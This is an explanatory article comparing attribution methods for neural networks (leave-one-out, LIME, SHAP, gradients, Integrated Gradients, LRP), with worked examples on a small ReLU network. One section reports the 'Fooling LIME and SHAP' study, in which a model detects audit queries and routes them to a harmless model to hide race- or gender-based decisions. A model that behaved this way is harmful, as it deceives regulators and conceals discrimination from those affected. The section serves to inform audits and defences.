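# Propagation-based attribution for neural networks, compared with gradient-based and prediction-based methods

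## What an attribution score is, and three ways to compute one

An attribution is a set of scores, one for each feature of an input, that measthe how much each feature contributed to one output of a model. Features can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a text or the columns of a table. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives an example in which a neural network predicts a low compressive strength for a sample of concrete. The scores show that little cement and a below-average age lowered the prediction, and that a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset this.

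People want such scores because a model can be accurate for bad reasons. In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) recall that the winning method in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition recognised horses by the copyright watermark on the pictures. Organisers and participants missed this for years, but a map of the pixels that mattered can reveal it from a single image.

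The dozens of attribution methods fall into three broad families. Prediction-based methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Gradient-based methods differentiate the output. Propagation-based methods pass the output back through the network, using rules that their designers chose for each kind of operation. The results often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the methods measure, not from error, and these differences are easiest to see on very small models.

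### What a network computes

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer below. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, and attribution methods do not change them. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

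A forward pass is one computation of a network's output from its input. In a classifier, it produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

A backward pass runs from the output to the input, layer by layer. In training, the backpropagation algorithm uses this pass to compute derivatives, which measure how much the prediction error would change with a small change in each weight. *Propagation-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022), a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, derives the simplest gradient explanation by differentiating the prediction instead of the error, and with respect to the inputs instead of the weights.

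### The definition, and why it needs a baseline

The function f maps an input x = (x1, …, xd) to one chosen output of the network. An attribution is a list of d numbers, one for each input feature. A positive number means that the feature pushed the output up, and a negative number means that it pushed the output down. For images, the list is usually shown as a red and blue heatmap. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) rightly start by choosing a target neuron, because each output has its own attribution. The pixels that raise the score for "car" may differ from those that raise the score for "truck". Researchers also attribute outputs to a network's internal components or to its training examples, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*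 (2025) argues that the techniques are largely the same for all three.

Attributions also depend on whether f is the target class's logit or its probability. Sarpong and Commey use the logit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, defines attribution for a function with values between 0 and 1, such as a probability. A feature that only lowers a rival class's logit raises the target's probability but doesn't change its logit, so it contributes to f only when f is the probability.

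Measuring a feature's contribution means comparing the output with what it would have been without the feature. Most networks have no input value that means "absent", so the user supplies a baseline, a reference input that stands for absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan look for a baseline at which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for an object recogniser. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a random sample from the training set, and a blurred copy of the image. Each choice can bias the scores. Under most methods that use a baseline, a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero by construction, so a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline even if the network has learned to detect dark shapes.

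Many methods are designed so that their scores add up to the output, or to the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline. This property is called conservation or completeness.

### The linear case

The three families of methods give the same attribution scores for a linear model f(x) = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b with a baseline of zero.

- Removal: setting feature i to zero takes the term w_i x_i out of the sum and leaves the rest, so the output falls by w_i x_i.
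- Gradient×Input: the derivative of f with respect to x_i is w_i, and multiplying it by the input value gives w_i x_i.
- Relevance, the score that a propagation-based method assigns: the output is a sum, and the plainest way to split a sum is to give each feature its own term, w_i x_i.

The bias b does not belong to any feature, so the scores add up to f(x) − b, which is the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline.

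Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments, x1 and x2, which together grow to 1.05·x1 + 10·x2 in ten years. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the total is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 comes from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. (The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure, evidently a typo.) They also prove that leave-one-out removal, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and the basic forms of the propagation methods LRP and DeepLIFT all give the same attributions on a linear model. Some later variants of LRP deliberately favour positive terms over negative ones, so their attributions can differ from w_i x_i even on a linear model.

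Real networks sometimes come close to this case. When Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network to classify film reviews, each word contributed to the output almost regardless of its context. All the methods they tested gave equivalent scores, so the choice of method for such a model is mostly a matter of convenience.

In deeper networks, however, the effect of one feature depends on the others. Ideally, the scores of any group of features would add up to the change in the output when the whole group is removed. The same paper states that these methods achieve this for all group sizes at once only if the model behaves linearly. A single number per feature cannot represent interactions, so every method has to leave out some information about them.

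### Three questions that a score can answer

In the investment example, the derivatives alone, 1.05 and 10, rank the investments in the opposite order from their contributions. The derivatives show where the next dollar would earn the most, but not how much each investment contributed to the 115,000 dollars.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) draws the same distinction for a network that detects cars. The network's derivatives show what would make the picture more or less of a car, not what makes it a car. Sensitivity analysis, an older technique, uses the squared derivatives as scores. These add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they break down the local variation of the output rather than its value.

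Removing a feature is a large change, so its effect cannot always be predicted from the derivatives at x. The effects of removing each feature also need not add up to any particular total. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, so each feature gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 even though the output is only 1.

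Dividing the output among the features is therefore a separate task, and the result depends on the baseline. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from its baseline value. For the product function, it gives each feature 1/2 if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from its baseline value. Both sets of scores are correct, but only for their respective baselines.

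A test by Ancona and colleagues shows the difference between removal and division in a trained network. They ranked the pixels in an image of a handwritten zero by leave-one-out and by Integrated Gradients, then deleted them in order of rank. At first, deleting pixels in the leave-one-out order changed the output faster, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order overtook it. Their explanation is that a pixel may hardly matter alone but matter a great deal once its neighbours are also gone. The test is more an illustration than proof because it used one image, but the mechanism is the same as in the product function.

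Covert and Lee conclude their comparison by saying that "no explanation is wrong, but some procedures are misaligned with user questions". This is a little generous, because a score can also fail to answer the question it was meant for. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well the scores reflect what the output depends on, always judged by a stated test.

### Function, derivative, graph

What separates the three families is what each of them takes the model to be.

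A prediction-based method queries the model on altered inputs and uses only its outputs. An early example, which Ancona and colleagues use as their benchmark, moves a grey patch across a photograph and records the probability of the correct class at each position. LIME is also prediction-based. It fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the network's outputs on inputs near x.

A gradient-based method needs a differentiable function. It uses the function's true derivatives at the input, at several nearby points, or at points along a path. The network's layers affect how efficiently the derivatives can be computed but not their values, because two networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives.

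Propagation-based methods treat the prediction "not as a function but as the output of a computational graph" (Gil-Fuster, Naujoks and colleagues, *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning*, 2024). A computational graph is a diagram of the calculation. Its nodes are operations, its arrows carry data from one operation to the next, and no path leads back to where it began (*Explanation Beyond Intuition*, 2025). The simplest such graph is a linear regression, with a weighted arrow from each input directly to the output, while a neural network has neurons between the inputs and the output.

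Propagation starts with the output value and moves backward through the computation graph. Each node divides its relevance among the nodes that feed it, using a rule for that kind of operation. Usually, a node passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* compares this to Kirchhoff's law, under which current is conserved at every junction of an electric circuit and therefore across the whole circuit. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the main method of this kind. DeepLIFT, a related method, passes back differences from the activations at a baseline. Because the scores depend on the graph, two networks that compute the same function by different steps can receive different relevances.

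Gradient-based and propagation-based methods both make a backward pass, but they differ in what they propagate. A method's family also doesn't determine what its scores measure. A plain gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, while Integrated Gradients uses the same kind of derivative to divide the output among the input features. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, also divide the output, but computing them requires only queries to the model.

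### Where authors draw the borders

Terminology varies between papers, so readers have to check it each time. Prediction-based methods are also called perturbation-based, removal-based, occlusion-based, model-agnostic or black-box methods. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "feature attribution" for them, though most authors use the term for all three families. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) sorts methods by how much access to the model they need, which gives a division close to the one used here: black-box methods, white-box methods that may use any layer, and "grey-box" methods that need only the gradient.

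Classifications differ most over LRP and DeepLIFT. Covert and Lee count every method with a backward pass as propagation-based, including Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey likewise put LRP and DeepLIFT in the same family as gradient methods. Samek and Müller group gradients with occlusion, because a gradient measures the response to a tiny perturbation, and treat propagation as separate because it uses the structure of the model. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) has four families and puts LRP under "decomposition-based".

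The better way to separate gradient-based from propagation-based methods is by whether they use true derivatives, because a function determines its own derivative, whereas someone has to choose a propagation rule and justify it. By this criterion LRP is a propagation method, though there is an argument for calling it a gradient method. Ancona and colleagues proved that one version of LRP equals the input multiplied by a modified derivative, in which the ratio of output to input at each nonlinearity replaces the slope. They add that this gradient reading holds only for certain nonlinearities. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) also notes that some methods send signals backwards that are not real gradients.

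Even so, a method can estimate gradient-like scores from queries alone, as Cai and Wunder (2023) do in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network is an invented example, made for this comparison and not taken from any published work. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

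h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = h1 + h2

Every weight is 1, except the weight from x2 to h1, which is −1. The input to explain is x = (2, 1). The forward pass gives h1 = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and h2 = ReLU(2 + 1) = 3, so y = 4. At the baseline (0, 0), both hidden neurons and the output are 0, so the scores from a method with the conservation property must sum to 4.

The first input has a positive weight into both neurons. The second lowers h1 and raises h2, and y combines these two effects. Near (2, 1), both neurons are active and the network behaves like a linear model, but it is not linear everywhere because h1 is zero whenever x2 exceeds x1.

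## Explaining from predictions alone

In the example network, each of the two features can either keep its value or take its baseline value, so a prediction-based method has only four inputs to run. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S keep their values and all others take their baseline values. At x = (2, 1) with a baseline of zero:

- v(none) = f(0, 0) = 0
- v(1) = f(2, 0) = 2 + 2 = 4
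- v(2) = f(0, 1) = 0 + 1 = 1
- v(both) = f(2, 1) = 1 + 3 = 4

Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values each combine these four numbers differently to produce two scores. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 published methods into this scheme. The methods differ in how they remove features, which quantity they track (usually the prediction, sometimes the prediction error), and how they summarise the results.

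### Removing one feature at a time

Leave-one-out compares the full input with inputs that lack a single feature:

score of feature i = v(all) − v(all except i)

This gives x1 a score of 4 − 1 = 3 and x2 a score of 4 − 4 = 0. The score for x2 is zero even though the network uses x2, because setting x2 to zero raises h1 from 1 to 2 and lowers h2 from 3 to 2, and the two changes cancel out.

The scores add up to 3 instead of 4 because leave-one-out never measures the effect of removing several features at once. The problem is clearest with redundant features. For example, max(x1, x2) equals 1 at (1, 1) and stays at 1 if either input alone drops to 0. Both features therefore score 0, even though removing both drops the output to 0. Covert and colleagues warn that every feature in a correlated group can score near zero in this way, even when the group is important.

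One remedy is to remove features in groups, for example by covering part of an image with a grey square. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to test whether a classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In another photograph, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to the text on a car, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore doesn't reliably show what determines the output.

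No square size is correct for every image. Ancona and colleagues occluded an image with squares of several sizes, and only the larger ones produced maps that focused on the main subject. A small square leaves most of the redundant pixels in place, while a large one removes them together but gives only one score for the whole patch, so it doesn't show which part mattered.

### Fitting a linear model to many removals

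Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input into components that a person can recognise, such as words or "superpixels" (patches of similar neighbouring pixels).
2. Draw random masks. A mask z′ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which components stay and which go.
3. Build the altered input z for each mask, for example by greying out the missing superpixels, and run the model to get f(z).
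4. Give each sample a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original input: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The user chooses the width σ.
5. Fit a linear model g(z′) = w0 + w1·z′1 + … + wd·z′d to the samples. The coefficients w1 to wd are the scores.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty Ω for complexity:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Ribeiro and colleagues use the penalty to limit the number of features with a non-zero score, so that a reader gets a short list.

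In the example network, all four inputs can serve as samples. If each removed feature halves a sample's weight, the weights are 1 for the full input, 1/2 for each input with one feature missing and 1/4 for the baseline. Without a complexity penalty, the best fit gives x1 a score of about 3.33 and x2 a score of about 0.33. No linear model fits all four outputs exactly. This one predicts 4.11 for the full input instead of 4, and its scores add up to 3.67.

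These numbers depend on the weights. If the weights fall off more steeply with distance, the scores approach the leave-one-out result of (3, 0). With equal weights, they become (3.5, 0.5). Covert and colleagues prove more generally that LIME's regression without a penalty gives exactly the leave-one-out scores if only the full input and the inputs with one missing feature have any weight. The choice of σ therefore partly determines what the scores measure, which is easy to overlook when a software package supplies a default.

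LIME can still be useful for finding gross errors, because this doesn't require precise scores. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

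The same paper describes two limits. First, the components may be unable to express what the model uses. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of present or absent superpixels can explain the label. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to x, a linear model may not describe it faithfully. The second problem is easier to detect because the user can check how well the linear model fits the samples.

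### Averaging over every order

In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In attribution, the features are the players. They start at their baseline values and switch to their actual values one at a time, and each feature gets the change in the output that occurs when it switches. Since this change depends on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

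| Order | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 |
| x2, then x1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The usual formula groups the orders by the set S of features that switched before feature i:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

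The table also shows why Shapley values have the conservation property. In every order, the changes add up to v(all) − v(none), so the features' average changes also add up to this difference. Shapley values also give credit to redundant features. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), whichever feature switches first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

In the example network, x2 gets a score of 0.5, which is the average of its effects in two cases. When x1 is zero, h1 is off, and x2 raises the output by 1 through h2. When x1 is 2, the effects of x2 on the two neurons cancel. No single removal changes the output by 0.5. Leave-one-out gives x2 a score of zero, which is cruder but can be checked directly by removing x2.

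Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values and several earlier methods together under the name SHAP. They considered all explanations that add up one score per feature, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the baseline output add up to the model's output. This is conservation under another name.
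- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whichever other features are present, then the feature's score does not fall.

People often cite the proof as a reason to prefer SHAP, but it holds only for a given v. It doesn't specify how to compute the output with some features missing, and different methods lead to different Shapley values.

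The exact formula needs the output for every subset of features, and their number doubles with each added feature. One way to estimate the result is to average over a random sample of orders. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead uses LIME's regression with no complexity penalty and a particular set of weights:

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

Here C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the linear model to match the outputs for those two sets exactly. With four features, subsets of one or three features have weight 1/4 and subsets of two have weight 1/8. Nearly empty inputs therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives nearly empty inputs little weight because they are far from x.

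In the example network, the regression's linear model must give 0 at the baseline and 4 at the full input, so the two scores must add up to 4. The other two outputs alone would give scores of 4 and 1, which add up to 5. Both outputs have the same weight, so the regression subtracts 0.5 from each score, giving (3.5, 0.5). *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) tested regression on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other using 3 of its 100, and found it much more accurate than averaging over sampled orders.

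Scores estimated from a sample have some random error. A single random order gives the example network scores of (4, 0) or (3, 1). With n random orders, the standard error of each score is 0.5/√n, or 0.05 for 100 orders, and halving the error takes four times as many orders. The scores add up to 4 for every order, so a correct total doesn't show that the sample was large enough. LIME's scores also vary from run to run, because each run draws new masks. Ribeiro and colleagues call their method "fairly robust" to this noise because distant samples have little weight, but repeating the run with a different random seed is a better check.

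### Searching for the smallest region that matters

Instead of drawing masks at random, an algorithm can search for the most informative one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel u a mask value m(u) between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep), and look for the mask m that minimises

λ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + f(Φ(x; m))

Φ(x; m) is the image after deletion, and f is the score of the target class. The first term penalises the deleted area, so the search finds a small region whose removal greatly lowers the score. The search uses gradient descent, so the method needs derivatives even though it measures the effect of a removal.

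A mask of this kind is easy to test. In one photograph of a truck, a propagation-based method had highlighted the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the probability of the truck class rose from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring the region found by their own mask lowered it substantially. This comparison favours their method because they had searched for a mask that would lower the probability.

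The search can also exploit quirks of the network. In one image, the mask should have deleted a pole but instead added sharp artificial patterns to the sky. The altered picture lowered the class score, but it was unlike anything in the training data. Fong and Vedaldi therefore shift the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search and force it to be smooth. Later work by Fong and others fixed the size of the region in advance and searched for the one with the greatest effect.

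### What stands in for a missing feature

The choice of baseline can change the sign of a score. If the baseline in the example network is (0, 2) instead of (0, 0), the four outputs become v(none) = 2, v(1) = 4, v(2) = 1 and v(both) = 4. Leave-one-out still gives (3, 0), but the Shapley values are now 2.5 and −0.5. The second value is negative because x2 is below its baseline, and lowering x2 lowers the output when x1 is zero.

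Some replacements also fail to remove the feature completely. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring leaves large objects such as mountains recognisable. For numerical columns in a table, LIME by default always draws the new value from a range that excludes the original value, so the altered input still depends on that value.

A user who doesn't want to rely on a single baseline can average over many replacements. This leaves three main definitions of v(S):

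- Single baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, r), where r holds the baseline values of the missing features.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], the average over values of the missing features drawn from the data, without regard to x_S.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average over values that occur together with x_S.

The first two can produce inputs that never occur in reality. Marginal replacement, for example, can combine one person's age of 20 with another person's 30 years of work experience. The explanation then depends on the network's outputs for such inputs, which may not be sensible because the network wasn't trained on anything like them. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional average, but to make them easier to compute, they assume that the features are independent, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one. The standard KernelSHAP software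 makes the same assumption.

Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs, and Covert and colleagues prove that it is the only option consistent with the laws of probability if v(S) is to represent a prediction from partial information. However, it can credit features that the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs a person's height in centimetres, and the data also contain the height in inches, which the model ignores. The person is 180 cm tall and the average is 170 cm. Marginal replacement gives Shapley values of 10 for the centimetre column and 0 for the inch column. Conditional replacement gives 5 for each, because the height in inches reveals the height in centimetres. The marginal values describe what the model uses, while the conditional values describe what information the features carry about the prediction. Marginal replacement is therefore usually better for explaining a model's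 behaviour, despite the unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

Conditional averages are also hard to compute for images. Zintgraf and colleagues approximated them by filling a removed patch with samples that depend only on the pixels around it. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) reports that this method took an average of 70 minutes to explain a prediction of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, even on a graphics processor.

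Text raises a similar problem. For a classifier that only counts words, LIME removes a word by setting its count to zero. A language model processes words in sequence, so the user has to delete the word or replace it with a placeholder. The result may be ungrammatical, or it may be fluent but mean something else, as when deleting "not" from "the film was not good" reverses its meaning. The number of subsets is also an obstacle, since a 20-word sentence has about a million. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for text models, mentions a variant called Partition SHAP, whose developers claim that the number of model evaluations it needs is only about the square of the number of features, or 400 for a 20-word sentence.

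### A model built to deceive LIME and SHAP

Unrealistic inputs also make deliberate deception possible. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) consider a company that wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let a regulator query it. The company adds a second model that detects whether an input looks like real data, and uses it to send real inputs to the discriminatory model and altered inputs to a harmless one. LIME and SHAP rely mostly on altered inputs, so they explain the harmless model.

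Slack and colleagues tested this on three datasets, one each about reoffending, violent crime and credit. The hidden model based its decisions entirely on race or, for credit, on gender. With the simplest version of the attack, LIME ranked a harmless feature first for every held-out case in the first two datasets and for 91% of cases in the third. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.

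SHAP was harder to deceive. The attack removed race or gender from first place in 84% to 100% of cases when the harmless model used one feature, but in only about 70% when it used two. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, which tends to spread the scores over several features when none is clearly the most informative. The deceptive models also made the same decision as the hidden model on only 75% to 91% of held-out cases, so the company would have lost some of the behaviour it wanted to protect. The SHAP results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the explanations never flagged race or gender as important for any test case, but they are still a serious concern for anyone who uses these methods to audit a model built by someone else.

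*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* concludes that explanations from LIME and SHAP are well founded only if nobody trained the model with malicious intent. Developers who explain their own models can usually assume this, but a regulator can't. Researchers are still developing defences against the attack, including *SHLIME* (2025), which uses Slack and colleagues' results on the reoffending data as its baseline.

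The most direct defence is to make the altered inputs realistic, for example by conditional sampling. One of Slack and colleagues' experiments supports this. When they weakened the detector until it could hardly tell altered inputs from real ones, both LIME and SHAP ranked race first again. However, a detector could still exploit any remaining difference between the samples and real data. Conditional sampling also brings back the problem of the two height columns. A model that ignores race could still get a non-zero score for it if race correlates with the features the model does use, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

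## Explaining with gradients

A single backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to every input feature, however many there are. Someone who can run one therefore doesn't need to try many altered inputs.

Near x = (2, 1), the example network computes y = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) = 2·x1. The gradient is therefore (2, 0).

### The plain gradient

The simplest score is the derivative itself, which measures sensitivity to small changes:

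score of feature i = ∂f/∂x_i

In the example network, raising x1 by 0.1 raises y by 0.2, while a small change in x2 has no effect.

For images, people often drop the gradient's sign. The saliency map, which Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) credit to Simonyan and colleagues in *Robust Explainability*, shows |∂f/∂x_i| for each pixel. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggest that the sign often depends on colour. Brightening a ball makes it more visible if it is white on a dark background, but less visible if it is dark on a light background.

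The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, which is a poor guide to how much each input contributed. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) ranked the pixels of ImageNet photographs by several methods and blurred the lowest-ranked ones first. With a better ranking, the logit of the correct class should stay high for longer. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, the gradient scored 3.62, slightly below a random ranking at 3.68, while Integrated Gradients scored 7.57. However, the gradient beat the random ranking on two of the paper's four measures.

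### Gradient×Input

Multiplying the derivative by the feature's value gives an estimate of its contribution:

score of feature i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Multiplying a feature's value by its gradient gives the amount the output would fall if the feature went to zero and the slope stayed constant. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes this as a first-order Taylor approximation and notes that researchers who study the inside of networks rediscovered it as "attribution patching".

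The scores in the example are (2·2, 1·0) = (4, 0). Leave-one-out gave x1 a score of only 3, because h1 switches off when x1 falls below 1, which halves the slope.

Heatmaps from Gradient×Input usually look sharper than those from plain gradients, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the heatmap even if the gradient has none.

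### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at x with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline x′:

score of feature i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, and at α = 1 it receives the actual input.

Conservation follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus:

1. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line.
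2. By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at that point.
3. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).
4. Integrating the sum in step 2 term by term gives the scores, so they add up to f(x) − f(x′).

A ReLU network has no derivative at the points where a neuron switches on or off. A straight line normally crosses only isolated points of this kind, which don't affect the integral.

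Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends checking whether the scores add up to the difference in outputs, and adding steps if they don't. This is a useful test of the numerical error, although errors in different features can cancel out.

The same paper describes how the scores revealed a flaw in a network that predicted whether a molecule was active against a biological target. Several atoms received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms, because the architecture failed to combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. In a model that classified questions by the type of answer they needed, the scores also showed that the name "charles" was a cue for a yes/no question.

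### Why the two methods agree without biases

Both hidden neurons of the example network are active everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) except at the starting point. The gradient along this line is (2, 0), so Integrated Gradients also gives (4, 0).

Integrated Gradients equals gradient × input for any ReLU network without biases if the baseline is zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the input of every neuron by α, so no neuron switches on or off and f(αx) = α·f(x). The gradient is therefore the same at every point between zero and x, and its average equals its value at x. The argument fails for networks with biases because biases don't shrink with the input, so neurons can switch on or off between zero and x.

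Hesse and colleagues used this result to build networks for which a single gradient gives the exact Integrated Gradients scores. They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases. The table gives the share of images for which the correct class was among the top five predictions, and the average relative difference between Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
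|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The remaining differences come from the finite number of steps in Integrated Gradients. Removing the biases also prevented the sharp drop in accuracy that the ordinary AlexNet showed when the photographs' contrast was lowered, because dimming the whole image scales all of the bias-free network's logits equally.

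These three networks lose little accuracy, though Hesse and colleagues don't claim the same for every network. Their method also fixes the baseline at zero. It suits developers who want to use attributions during training, when speed matters most, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing network with biases.

### What the path and the baseline add

With a baseline of (0, 2), the example network's output rises from 2 to 4 along the line to (2, 1). For the first two thirds of the line, h1 is off and the gradient is (1, 1). For the last third, the gradient is (2, 0). The average gradient is (4/3, 2/3), and multiplying it by the changes in the inputs, 2 and −1, gives scores of about 2.67 and −0.67. Their sum equals the output's rise of 2, as it should, but x2 now has a negative score instead of zero. The Expected Gradients method averages such scores over many baselines.

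The scores also depend on the path taken from the baseline to the input. Every path gives scores with the same total, but different paths can divide that total differently among the features. In the example network with a baseline of zero, the two orders used to compute the Shapley values are two such paths, and they give scores of (4, 0) and (3, 1). Integrated Gradients instead changes all features together, each at a rate proportional to its total change.

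Sundararajan, Taly and Yan prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with identical roles and values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four new versions. One of these uses four axioms, including conservation and the requirement that any feature the function ignores gets a score of zero.

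These proofs don't show which division of the output a user should prefer. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the point, so Integrated Gradients gives it the entire output of 1. Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

For images, following the straight line means fading the picture in from black. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this is often a poor choice because large structures and fine noise can affect the gradients differently. Its path introduces the dominant structures first and the details later, and the paper reports that this produces cleaner maps.

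### Saturation

A feature can be important and still have a gradient of zero. This happens when the output has levelled off, which is called saturation. If a function rises until x = 1 and is flat after that, its derivative at x = 2 is zero, even though setting x to zero would lower the output. The plain gradient and Gradient×Input both give this feature a score of zero.

Integrated Gradients solves this problem because the path from the baseline crosses the slope. When only one feature differs from the baseline, conservation guarantees that this feature receives the whole change in the output. But if the baseline also lies on the flat part, for instance at x = 1.5, the score is still zero.

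### Shattered gradients

The gradient can also change abruptly between almost identical inputs. In the example network, it jumps from (2, 0) to (1, 1) when x2 rises above x1. A deep network has a vast number of boundaries where the gradient jumps like this.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in untrained networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

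They explain this by noting that the derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if all its neurons are active. They assume that half the neurons in each layer are active for any input, and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Half the neurons active for one input are then also active for the other, so each layer halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common. After L layers, the correlation between the two inputs' gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 after ten layers.

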